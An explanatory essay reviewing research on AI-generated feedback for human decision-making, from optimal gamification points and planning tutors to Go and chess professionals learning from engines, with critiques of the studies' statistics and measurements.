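Most designers can't change real-world payoffs, but they can award points alongside them. In a second experiment, Lieder and Griffiths kept the flight game but divided the payoffs by ten and called them dollars. They also gave some players stars, which had no monetary value but counted towards promotion from trainee pilot to captain. Three groups received the optimal points, each in a different format, and a fourth group received none.

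| Format | Median true result per round |
|---|---|
| No points | −$0.73 |
| Stars shown next to the dollars | −$0.50 |
| Stars that combine points and dollars in one number | +$0.17 |
| Points built into the dollar payoffs | +$0.42 |

Stars shown next to the dollars had no significant effect (p = 0.83). The instructions explained that the better flight was the one with the higher sum of stars and dollars, but players had to do the addition for both flights. In Smithsville, for example, the flight to Jonesville offered $14 and −13.1 stars, and the flight to Brownsville offered $3 and −9.8 stars. The sums are 0.9 and −6.8, so Jonesville is far better, even though it has fewer stars. The worse flight had more stars in four of the six cities, so anybody who went by stars alone was often misled, even though the points were mathematically optimal.

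The combined stars worked about as well as rewriting the payoffs, and the difference was not significant. Players with combined stars were told they would earn the most by always taking the flight with more stars. Doing so would have earned them about $0.92 a round, so the median player evidently didn't always follow the tip.

### Two to-do lists

To study procrastination, the same group then recruited people online to write five essays within ten days. Those who finished all five earned 20 dollars, while the rest earned only 3 dollars for each hour's worth of completed work. The 111 people who signed up to the website each saw one of four lists.

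| To-do list | People | Finished all five essays |
|---|---|---|
| No points | 29 | 58.6% |
| The same number of points for every essay | 28 | 53.6% |
| Optimal points | 28 | 78.6% |
| Optimal points displayed as dollars | 26 | 92.3% |

In the two groups with optimal points, 85 per cent of participants completed all the essays, compared with 56 per cent in the two comparison groups. Nearly all of the difference came from whether participants completed a first essay, which 87 per cent did in the groups with optimal points and 60 per cent did in the others. About 95 per cent of those who completed one essay went on to complete them all.

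The evidence for points alone is weaker than the combined result. Of the 28 people who saw optimal points, 22 finished, compared with 32 of the 57 in the comparison groups (p ≈ 0.04 on a standard test). The dollar display did better, but no group saw equal dollar amounts for every essay, so the dollar signs themselves may explain part of its success, perhaps by reminding people of the $20 prize.

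People also had little to plan, because they had to write all five essays to get the prize and could write them in any order. The points could only have helped them stick to the obvious plan rather than find a better one.

The next experiment did involve a choice. The list now had ten essays, divided into two projects that each took about an hour and a half. Finishing one project paid 20 dollars, and finishing the other paid 1 dollar. The optimal method gave positive points to essays in the valuable project and negative points to the rest. A simpler scheme gave points by length and so treated the two projects alike.

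With optimal points, 11 per cent of people worked on the 1-dollar project, compared with 33 per cent of those without points and 42 per cent of those with points for length. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004). Of those with optimal points, 42 per cent finished the valuable project, compared with 35 per cent of those without points and 37 per cent of those with points for length, but chance could easily explain those gaps. So the optimal points kept people away from the 1-dollar project, but there is no good evidence that they helped more people finish the valuable one.

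People did not report feeling manipulated. Ratings of autonomy and intrusion were similar in all three groups, but the statistics imply that the comparison included only 49 people's answers, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Can people game the points?

The designers claim that nobody can game points of this kind and that the points will never encourage counterproductive behaviour. This is right in one sense, because nobody can collect them by going in circles and every route through the task earns the same number of them. The flat bonus, the bicycle's reward and many schemes that pay people by the hour or by the item lack these safeguards.

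But the theorem applies to the states a person is really in, and an app can award points only for what it measures. In the experiment with five essays, the website crossed off a task once the submission had enough words. No choice of potential would have stopped someone from pasting in filler, being recorded as in the state "essay written", and collecting the points.

The program must also calculate points using the person's own γ. The translator with rent due has a γ of 0.5, so she should keep working (350 against 237.50 for the course). Suppose a program with γ set to 1 gives her points based on its own V*, and she values a point as much as a euro. Working in week one then earns −400 points and the course earns +100. When she adds all three weeks' points to her income and discounts the sums at her own rate, she gets −200 for working throughout and 0 for the course. The points no longer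 cancel because the program discounted them at a different rate, so she takes the course, which is the wrong choice by her own preferences.

In an experiment, the researchers decide that one project is worth 20 dollars and another is worth 1, but on a real to-do list somebody has to supply these values. *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2021) describes a program in which users enter a value for each goal and a time estimate for each task. The program multiplies the time estimates by 1.39 because people tend to underestimate how long work takes. It also needs a value for stopping work and enjoying oneself, which Stojcheski and colleagues concede they chose arbitrarily.

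A list of 20 tasks has over a million possible combinations of finished and unfinished tasks, so the program takes further shortcuts by splitting the list into goals and planning to complete one goal before starting the next. This fails when deadlines require switching between goals, as in an example from Stojcheski and colleagues with two goals of two tasks each. A person can meet every deadline in that example only by alternating between the goals, and their method doesn't find that order.

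The program also assumed that people could finish everything on time. Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning*, report that it gave the wrong incentives when they couldn't, and describe a new version that can drop a goal that can't be finished in time. In one of their examples, the most valuable goal is worth 5,000 points but takes about 500 units of time and is due after 50. Once the other goals are complete, the best remaining task earns 7 points and stopping work earns about 10, so the points favour stopping. That result depends on how much the person values leisure, which the program can't work out.

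Consul and colleagues tested the new version on 28 invented to-do lists, using a simulated worker that always picks the task with the most points. Given the numbers entered, the new version's shortcuts did as well as an exact calculation on every list. They did not test whether people enter the right numbers or would be happy with the results.

Some of the difficulty comes from how people respond to points. Gains and losses cancel only if losing 3 points hurts exactly as much as gaining 3 points pleases. If a user enjoys the gains and ignores the losses, or if the designer hides the losses to keep the app pleasant, going in circles becomes rewarding again. People can also come to want the points for their own sake, which philosophers call value capture.

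Adding a constant to every payoff is also risky. It was harmless in the flight game because chance decided when a round ended. If people can choose when to stop, an extra 2 points per action rewards them for continuing.

The display formats raise a harder problem, because the theorem describes a person who adds the points to the task's rewards and plans ahead. A poor potential is at worst a nuisance to such a person, since the sum still includes the real rewards. But showing stars next to the dollars, which leaves the adding to the player, didn't help. The combined stars did help, and they work best when a person ignores the immediate payoff altogether. If the translator sees 0 for the course and −200 for working, she should take the course. If she then adds this week's money, she gets −100 for the course and 0 for working, and goes back to her short-sighted choice.

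So the successful format requires complete deference, which is the "replaced" case in the Tower of Hanoi analysis. A player who defers gets the full benefit when the machine's model is right, but has no calculation of their own left to correct it when the model has the wrong payoffs, the wrong γ or the wrong value for an evening off.

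## Should a machine grade the choice, grade the thinking, or give a rule?

In the flight game, the machine did the planning and players only had to read off the result. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), a team that included Lieder and Griffiths, tried to teach people to plan for themselves. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, they gave people metacognitive feedback, which is feedback on how they reached a decision rather than on what they decided. A chess coach gives this kind of feedback when she points out that a pupil never checked the opponent's replies.

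A machine can only grade thinking it can observe, so the team built a game in which players plan by clicking. A spider starts in the middle of a web and takes three steps to one of six ends. Every place on the web holds a gain or a loss in virtual dollars, drawn again each round. The amounts are 2 or 4 dollars at the first step, 4 or 8 at the second and 24 or 48 at the third, and gains are as likely as losses. Each place's value stays hidden until the player clicks on it and pays 1 dollar.

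Each click stands for one thought about the future, like looking up a possible destination before a road trip. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes a way to estimate, from the clicks and their order, which of 79 strategies a person used in each round, from not planning at all to examining every end of the web.

### Putting a price on a thought

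A click is worth how much it improves the decision, minus the fee. Suppose a player can click once and must then move. With no information, every route is worth 0 on average. If the click reveals a gain, she takes that route, and if it reveals a loss, she takes another.

| Place she clicks on | Possible amounts | Average profit from one click |
|---|---|---|
| First step | ±2, ±4 | $0.50 |
| Second step | ±4, ±8 | $2 |
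| Third step | ±24, ±48 | $17 |

A real player can go on clicking, so the full calculation includes the value of later clicks. It uses a Q-value for steps of thinking:

Q(b, c) = E[r(b, c, b′) + max Q(b′, c′)]

Here b is what the player has seen so far, c is the next click or the decision to stop, b′ is what she will know afterwards, and E is the average over what the click might reveal. The reward r is −1 for a click and, for stopping, the expected total of the best route given what she knows. The maximum is over all the steps c′ open to her next.

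Callaway and colleagues solved this by working backwards. The best strategy is to look at the ends first and set off as soon as a +48 appears, without checking what lies on the way. It takes a little over three clicks and earns about 40 dollars a round.

The loss from a poor step is the Q-value of the best available step minus the Q-value of the step the player took. The same quantity set the optimal points in the flight game, but here it set a waiting time of 2 + *a* × loss seconds. The team chose *a* so that players who moved without clicking at all waited 42 seconds, making *a* about one second per dollar of loss. A pointless click near the centre loses at most its 1-dollar fee, so the wait is at most 3 seconds.

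During the wait, the program highlighted the nodes worth clicking and showed the message "You should have inspected one of the highlighted nodes." Players who kept clicking when they should have moved got a message about that instead.

These grades depend on the fee set for thinking, which Callaway and colleagues acknowledge only approximates mental effort and time. If the fee is too high for a particular person, the tutor will penalise her for thinking as long as she should.

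### What the tutored players could do

In the first experiment, 151 people played 10 training rounds and then 20 test rounds without feedback. During training, one group received grades on their planning and another received grades on the spider's first move, with similar delays and messages such as "You should have moved left". A third group received no feedback. A test score of 0 matches a random route, and 100 matches the best strategy. Later experiments kept these three groups and changed the task.

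| Test | Planning graded | First move graded | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same web | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight task | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step flight task, 24 hours later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Web with equal amounts at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

On the original web, the whole benefit came from the habit of looking at an end first. Players whose planning had been graded did this in 97.7 per cent of test rounds, compared with 66.1 per cent for players without feedback. Starting there was worth about 67 points, so the difference in how often the groups did so would account for a gain of about 21 points, more than enough to explain the actual gain of 17. Scores were also strongly bimodal, with people tending to do either very well or badly. The tutor seems to have worked by teaching the habit to people who lacked it.

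The habit carried over to a harder task, in which players routed a plane through five steps and paid 3 dollars per click. It was still there a day later. Scores were higher after 24 hours, but different people took the two tests and about one in six of those in the delayed group didn't return the next day, so the difference doesn't mean people improved overnight.

People learned less of the strategy when it was complicated. On the web with equal amounts at every step, the best plan has no simple description. Only 16.8 per cent of tutored players used a sophisticated strategy close to it, though just 0.6 per cent did without feedback. *Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024) reports a similar result for a tutor that teaches people to select projects. Tutored people did best, but they followed one part of the taught strategy only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people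 without a tutor.

The gain was also much smaller on a task that looked different. Players had to plan a cheap road trip ending in any city with an airport, and could look up hotel prices by typing city names into a slow search engine. Hotels cost $100 to $380 in airport cities and $130 to $145 elsewhere, so it was worth checking the airport cities first, but nobody told the players this. Tutored players scored 8 points more than those without feedback (p = 0.023 on a one-sided test), but their lead over players whose moves were graded was not significant.

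Before the trip, the program told everyone that the web game was a metaphor for life and asked how its lesson might apply to planning a road trip. Even with this prompting, tutored players checked an airport hotel first in only 46.3 per cent of trips, compared with 39.4 per cent in each of the other two groups that had played the web game. Callaway and colleagues expect transfer outside the laboratory to be even weaker.

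### The penalty and the hint

The tutor both made people wait and showed them what they should have done. To separate these effects, Callaway and colleagues ran the web game with 417 new people in four groups.

| Feedback during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8 |
| Delay only | 77.7 |
| Hint only | 71.8 |
| Delay and hint | 87.5 |

Only the combination did significantly better than no feedback. Callaway and colleagues conclude that both parts matter and that the delay is especially important because it acts as a punishment that drives learning. The scores don't really support the claim that the delay is especially important, since the delay alone added less than 2 points.

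A simpler possible explanation for the combination's success is that the delay gave people time to read the hint. The hint stayed on the screen for as long as the player had to wait, which was only one second without the penalty. That is very little time to study a diagram and work out the pattern behind it. An experiment could check this by showing the hint for as long as the penalty lasts, without calling the wait a penalty.

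### Why did grading the move fail here?

Grades on moves helped people solve the Tower of Hanoi, and people probably learned something from them. In the web game, the test showed no learning from such grades. The following explanation for this difference is a hypothesis, because nobody has compared the two tasks in one experiment.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player can see everything that makes a move good or bad, and the rules never change. If the feedback is "bad move", she can look at the discs and try to work out what was wrong. Anything she discovers, for instance that she blocked the largest disc, will be useful in later puzzles. She can also move the disc back straight away.

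In the web game, the best direction depends on hidden amounts that change every round, so the feedback "You should have moved left" may be correct for one round but doesn't help the player choose in the next. At most, she may learn from repeated messages like this that she should look before she moves, but not where to look.

The grades could also be unfair, because the program judged each move with full knowledge of the web, including amounts the player had not uncovered. Somebody who follows the best strategy perfectly will still set off in the wrong direction in about one round in five, usually because another route also ends in +48 and has better places along the way, while somebody who guesses without clicking will be right in about one round in three. A learner who took these grades seriously would sometimes abandon good planning after a penalty or keep guessing after a success.

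The program could instead have judged each move by what the player had already seen. That would have been fairer, but it would probably have approved nearly every move, because someone who has uncovered a +48 will go there. People make their mistakes earlier, when they decide where to look, which is the best argument for grading the thinking in this kind of task.

If the hypothesis is right, grades on moves should work in the web game when the amounts stay the same from round to round, and they should teach less in the Tower of Hanoi if players have to pay to see each disc. Another possible explanation is that web-game players graded on their moves got too little feedback. They received one grade per round, while Tower of Hanoi players received at least eight per puzzle and players graded on their planning received one per click.

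Grading the thinking is also hard in practice, because most thinking produces no clicks for a program to record. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) lists as an advantage of click-based games that the tutor can track exactly what the learner knows. Tower of Hanoi players, however, plan in their heads. Callaway and colleagues suggest starting with work that people already do on a computer, such as screening job applications, where a program could record whether a recruiter looks at an applicant's gender before the qualifications.

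### Learning a rule without its limits

In a follow-up experiment, Callaway and colleagues moved tutored players to an environment where the taught strategy was neither especially good nor especially bad. The players kept using it. The researchers take this as evidence that the players had learned a concrete procedure rather than gained insight into the environment's structure.

In every training round, the largest amounts were at the ends, so "look at the ends first" and "look first where the most is at stake" led to the same clicks and the same grades. Players therefore had no way to tell which rule they were learning. Only the second rule transfers safely to tasks where the largest amounts are elsewhere.

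This failure did little damage in the follow-up because the strategy was still reasonable. It would matter more when the early steps are the risky ones. Callaway and colleagues think designers should solve this problem before releasing such tutors for real decisions. An obvious remedy is to include some training rounds where the large amounts lie near the centre, so that people see the habit fail.

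Other researchers have tried to teach when to use a strategy as well as how. Abdelshiheed, Hostetter and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to adapt such lessons to logic students who were learning to work backwards from a conclusion. Six weeks later, the students took a probability course that supports only working backwards. The course can test whether they remember the strategy, but not whether they recognise when it is the wrong one to use.

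### Stating the rule in words

If people end up learning a rule anyway, a machine could give it to them. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) turns strategies found by reinforcement learning into flowcharts. In a large experiment, the flowcharts improved decisions more than performance feedback that also showed people the right choice after a mistake. But people found the flowcharts tedious to follow, so *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) converts them into step-by-step instructions, which helped people plan a road trip and choose a mortgage.

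Feedback on choices achieved so little in the web game that a rule could easily beat it, so the more interesting comparison is between a rule and graded planning. Lieder, Callaway and colleagues (2018) report that practice with the tutor had benefits beyond those of a verbal description of the best strategy. Evidently, people who know the rule don't necessarily have the habit of using it, at least for a while.

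### One tip for a busy kitchen

A single sentence of advice can still help a lot if it concerns the right decision. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a game in which players run a kitchen and try to serve four burgers as fast as possible. Each burger must be chopped, cooked and plated, in that order, and the three virtual workers differ in how many time steps they take.

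| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The tips were advice and not feedback, but the researchers chose them with the same Q-values that a grading program would use:

1. Train a program by trial and error until it plays well, and estimate the Q-value of each action from its play.
2. Record people playing without tips. The researchers used the slowest quarter of the players, who had the most to gain.
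3. Take a possible rule, go through the records, and replace the person's action with the rule's action wherever the rule applies.
4. Add up the Q-values, and pick the rule with the highest total.

The researchers also discarded rules that rarely applied and rules that the program itself broke more than half the time. The method assumes that a tip won't much change the situations people get into. The Q-values also assume excellent play after the recommended action, but someone who needs a tip is unlikely to play that well.

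More than 2,300 people then played with this tip, no tip, or one of two alternatives. One was the tip that earlier players had most often recommended. The other came from a simpler program that identified the most common actions in the best strategy, without accounting for how much each action mattered.

With all three workers, the chosen tip was "Chef should never plate". Players who saw it finished their last round in 22.5 steps on average, and 35 per cent of them reached the optimum of 20, compared with 24 to 29 per cent in the other groups. In a harder version, the chef left after two rounds and the tip became "Server should cook twice". Of the players who saw this tip, 19 per cent reached the new optimum of 34 steps, compared with less than 1 per cent in every other group. Players without a tip needed four rounds to play as well as tipped players did in their first.

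Earlier players had recommended "Server should cook once", which was the right idea but one burger too few. The simpler program produced "Sous-chef should plate twice". This tip is part of the best strategy, yet people who saw it did worse than people with no tip. It concerns the end of the game, when little can be gained, and players couldn't work out what had to happen earlier to make it useful.

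### Did people go beyond the tip?

Players who saw "Server should cook twice" also started having the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once, although their tip mentioned neither. Bastani and colleagues conclude that people combined the tip with their own experience. Some of this may have happened automatically, since a server who spends 24 steps cooking has little time to chop. But reaching 34 steps requires several other correct decisions, including how to order the server's tasks, so the players who managed it had worked out a lot themselves.

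The players didn't just defer to the tip, either. Few followed it at first, because a server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and the earlier rounds had taught them to keep the server away from the stove. The share who followed it more than doubled over four rounds. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), quotes several players who said they had ignored the tip at first and later found that it helped. One of them had tried it only after running into trouble. Another player used it in two rounds, did badly both times and gave it up. The tip stayed on the screen until the end, so nobody knows how these players would have done without it.

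A follow-up with 1,496 people tested whether getting more players to follow the tip would improve their results. Some players received extra pay for following it in the first two rounds after the chef left. In the last round, after the payments had stopped, they were still 18 percentage points more likely to follow the tip than players who had only seen it, but they finished just 0.4 of a step sooner. Paying players and also telling them that top players followed the tip raised compliance by 13 points and saved 0.01 of a step. Players who were paid to have the server cook still had to work out what everyone else should do in the meantime.

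## What happened to Go and chess players who trained with machine evaluations?

The people who played the web and kitchen games were new to them and trained only briefly. Professional Go players had already spent much of their lives on the game when machine evaluations arrived, and they have now trained with those evaluations for years. They also had their own goal, winning, long before any machine graded them.

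In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. An engine is a program that plays the game and evaluates positions. A modern Go engine lists possible moves, gives a win probability for each, and shows the moves it predicts will follow.

The win probability is in effect a Q-value. The only reward in Go comes at the end of the game, and it can be set at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With a discount factor (γ) of 1, the expected total reward after a move is the chance of winning. If the best move gives a player a 56 per cent chance and she plays a move that gives her 52 per cent, she has lost 4 percentage points.

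Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, warn that the term "win probability" is a simplification. Like any Q-value, the number depends on how play continues, and the engine assumes play at roughly its own level. A position may be worth 60 per cent only because of a long, precise attack that no human would find.

After a game, players can use an engine to grade every move and show what would have been better, which is feedback that includes the correct answer. Before a game, they can use one to prepare openings, which is closer to advice. Studies of professionals can't separate the effects of these two uses. But professionals aren't allowed to use engines during official matches, so their games show how well they play without help.

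### Better moves, mostly early in the game

Shin and colleagues analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and early 2020. For each move they computed a gap:

gap = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move)

The average gap was 3.52 percentage points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the loss.

Professionals first saw superhuman play in March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. They could study AlphaGo's moves but not its evaluations. In October 2017, a free engine called Leela Zero let anyone see evaluations and expected continuations. The gap barely changed between the two events and then clearly narrowed, with nearly all of the change in each player's first 50 moves.

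South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Players who were serving had little access to engines, and their gap stayed roughly flat while other players' gap fell. Soldiers also had less time to practise and could play in at most one tournament a month, which could also explain the difference. But the other players had been practising all along and improved only once the engines were available, so the engines are the most likely cause.

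Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the AI's reasoning rather than from its actions. This is a slight overstatement, because Leela Zero showed numbers and sequences of moves without giving reasons for either. Players could also use it to analyse any position, including those where they had made mistakes, while with AlphaGo they could only study the games it had played. Being able to choose positions may have helped players as much as the evaluations did.

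Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement in 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. They date the change from February 2017, when an earlier free engine, Leela, came out. Before its release, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's best move. Afterwards, the gap was 0.756 points smaller on average, a fall of about 30 per cent. The sample averages exactly 30 moves per game, so these figures describe only part of each game.

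Players improved mainly by making fewer errors that reduced their win probability by 10 percentage points or more, and by losing less win probability on their worst mistake. Younger players gained more than older ones, and weaker professionals gained more than stronger ones.

Players also tried more new moves. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites later work on Go by Shin and others that found greater novelty went together with better decisions after the engines arrived. This is a correlation, and a move can be new to human play because an engine suggested it, in which case only the first professional to copy it is playing something new.

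### Did players learn reasons or memorise moves?

Players improved mainly in the opening, where memory helps most. Openings recur, so a player can study them at home and repeat the engine's choices. Shin and colleagues found little improvement by the middle of the game, when the position is usually one that nobody has seen before.

The players' use of time suggests the same thing. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the first eight moves in a corner, for which players have developed standard sequences over centuries. Professionals now spend less time on these sequences and more on later stages that they can't prepare. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* raises the hypothesis that people copy AI solutions and then keep passing them on.

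Memory is unlikely to explain everything, though. After 50 moves each, the two players have put about 100 stones on the board, far more than a corner sequence, and opponents don't have to follow the prepared line. A player who had learned a sequence without understanding it wouldn't know how to respond when the opponent departed from it.

The pattern also fits the explanation suggested earlier for why grades on moves failed in the web game. Players learn more from a grade on a move when the same situation comes up again, as it does in Go openings.

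### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A better test of understanding uses positions that the player has not seen. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games.

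The researchers looked for concepts inside the program in four steps:

1. Take a position and compare the line of play AlphaZero prefers with lines it considered and rejected. Each position along a line produces a list of internal activations, z.
2. Find a direction v in the space of activations that separates them, so that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. Among all such directions, choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps the concept simple. For plans that avoid something, reverse the inequality.
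3. Find other positions that fit the same direction, and use them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. Keep the concept only if this student gets better at examples it hasn't seen.
4. Discard the concept if patterns from human games can reconstruct v as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games can.

Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

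| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero's line also put the bishop there, but first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king. That weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four.

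These results are encouraging, but they come from four people and about a hundred puzzles. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but their standard error of 0.12 looks too small. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 and a p-value of about 0.02 at best. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

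The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this strong already look for unusual ideas. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped to test this. The researchers made that comparison only for the machine student, which learned faster from examples of a concept than from random positions.

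### Who asks for feedback?

Amateurs can more easily avoid studying their mistakes than professionals, who have strong reasons to do so. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed 52,251 people on Lichess, a free chess site where players can ask the engine Stockfish to grade a finished game. The site doesn't record which player asked, so the researchers used up to 50 games per person against bots, where the human almost certainly made the request.

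Only 29 per cent of players had any of these games analysed. They asked for feedback after about 21 per cent of wins but 11 per cent of losses, although they could probably have learned more from the losses. Stronger players were more willing to look at their losses.

The choice of which games to analyse seemed at first to matter. Each analysed loss was associated with a 0.05-point increase in later accuracy and each analysed win with a 0.05-point decrease, and overall the two cancelled out. These effects are small. The average game scored 88 out of 100, and a player would have to analyse 20 losses to gain one point.

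Even the gain from studying losses may reflect motivation, since players who are keener in a given month will both study more losses and practise more. Riedl and Bogert tried to remove this influence by predicting when people would ask for feedback, using factors that should affect their play only through feedback. They then controlled for what the prediction left unexplained, as a proxy for motivation. The effect of feedback fell to zero, and they conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much without it.

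The study's correction for motivation is less convincing than its conclusion suggests. One of the two predicting factors was whether the player had used the analysis feature before, which is supposed to measure only whether the player knew about it. But keen players probably try the feature sooner, so this factor may also reflect the motivation that the method is meant to remove. The other factor, how many games other people analysed that day, predicted very little. The study gives good reason to distrust simple comparisons of users and non-users, but it doesn't establish that feedback is useless.

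The finding about inequality has the same problem. Riedl and Bogert argue that access to AI feedback widens the skill gap, because accuracy rose by 0.037 points per analysed game among stronger players and by 0.021 among weaker ones. They acknowledge that they did not correct these figures for motivation. If feedback has no effect of its own, the gap would have widened without it.

Among professionals, by contrast, weaker Go players improved more than stronger ones. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity*, a study of professional shogi (Japanese chess), similarly found that AI narrowed differences in innate ability among players of the same age. Perhaps feedback helps weaker players catch up when everybody studies hard and helps them less when studying is optional, but nobody has tested this directly.

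### Everyone has the same teacher

Choi and colleagues' study of corner sequences covered nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. The old favourites quickly disappeared. The most popular new sequence had hardly ever occurred before the engines, and soon made up 18.7 per cent of the total. Variety fell sharply:

| Measure | Before engines | After engines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four most common sequences | 8–13% | Up to 37% |
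| Chance that two random games share a sequence | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |
| Share of 2021's ten favourites, top tenth of players | 4.0% (in 2003) | 66.8% (in 2021) |
| Share of 2021's ten favourites, bottom tenth of players | 2.5% (in 2003) | 52.6% (in 2021) |

Choi and colleagues suggest that the best players adopted the new sequences more than weaker players did because they could work out why the moves were good and how to continue. Weaker professionals still improved more, which is compatible with this explanation because they had more room to improve.

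Chess players on Lichess also tended to repeat their openings more as they used more feedback. To test whether feedback was the cause, Riedl and Bogert examined 42 updates to the site. The variety of openings fell by 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.043) in the 15 days after updates whose release notes mentioned "analysis". It rose by 0.19 standard deviations after other updates. The test is indirect, because a mention of analysis in the release notes doesn't show that more players used it.

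Less variety can mean fewer bad moves. Riedl and Bogert admit that they can't fully rule this out, but reply that the loss of variety was concentrated among people who had used AI feedback. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because those people would also have been the ones who learned to avoid bad openings.

Players who learn from the same engine also learn the same mistakes. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo called Master beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 a few months later. If every professional had copied Master and stopped experimenting, only a better machine could have shown them Master's mistakes. Players who enjoy an unusual style also lose something when the engine's highest-rated moves become the norm, even if they win slightly more often.

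### When the teacher also marks the exam

Most of these studies share a measurement problem. Shin and colleagues and Choi and colleagues scored moves with an engine, so a player who copies that engine will, by definition, show no gap between their moves and the engine's. Similarly, Schut and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's own move.

If the engine overrates a certain corner move by 3 percentage points, players who switch to it from an equally good move will appear to improve by 3 points, although their chances of winning have not changed. This objection applies less to Riedl and Bogert's finding of no effect, because Stockfish both gave the feedback and scored the later games, which should have made an improvement easier to find.

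For Go and chess, a good reply is that engines win, and the rules decide who has won regardless of how an engine evaluates its own moves. Riedl and Bogert calculate that Magnus Carlsen at his peak would win about 12 games in 1,000 against Stockfish. In Go, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 and reports that no human has passed 3,900. Under the standard formula, a player rated 3,900 would score about 6 points in 10,000 games against AlphaGo Zero.

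A match in July 2026 showed how large the difference still is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points of territory, against the engine KataGo. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that he had five hours per game plus extra time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He also won the third, as the Korean journalist 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

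A program this strong must generally prefer moves that win, but some small differences in its evaluations may be wrong, and its best move may not be the best one for a human. In the second game, Shin Jin-seo chose an opening that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He chose it by judging what he could handle, which an evaluation based on the engine's own play doesn't take into account.

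Results against other people are therefore better evidence than the engine's scores. Choi and colleagues report that professionals who make better moves win more. Game results can't show that professionals have improved as a group, however, because one player's win is another's loss.

Many other fields have no agreed winner. Suppose a language model comments on students' essays and then gives the revised versions higher marks. The students may be writing better, or they may have learned what gets high marks from the model, and there is no equivalent of a match to show which. A teacher could have the essays judged by readers who don't know which students had feedback, but the readers may disagree about what makes an essay good.

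Some fields outside games avoid this difficulty. A weather forecaster can check a prediction against the actual weather. But a doctor choosing between a longer life and fewer side effects needs to know what the patient wants, which a machine's record on average survival can't show. If experts are judged only by the machine's own score, those who adopt its arbitrary preferences will appear to have improved.

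## What remains when the feedback is switched off?

Official matches regularly test Go professionals without their engines, but most people who work with a machine never face such a test. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist Deming (2026) describes a course at Brown University whose rules supposedly banned AI. Students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home midterm. The professor then announced a supervised, in-person final, and students averaged 49 per cent on it. The final may have been harder, and many students dropped the course rather than take it. Still, the professor could have learned very little from the midterm about what the class knew.

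Help raises scores while it is available, whether or not anyone learns. Suppose a class with a helpful program scores 90 in practice and a class without it scores 60. On a later test without the program, the second class scores 65. If the first class now scores 75, the program taught its students something extra. If it scores 65, the program helped only while it was running, and if it scores 55, the students would have learned more without it. The first class's score falls in all three cases, so the program's effect on learning has to be judged by comparing the two classes on the later test.

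### The guidance hypothesis

Researchers who study movement skills faced this problem long before AI. In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed experiments on feedback and found that almost all of them had measured people only while the feedback continued. In the few that tested people again days later without feedback, those who had received less of it made more errors in practice but fewer on the later test.

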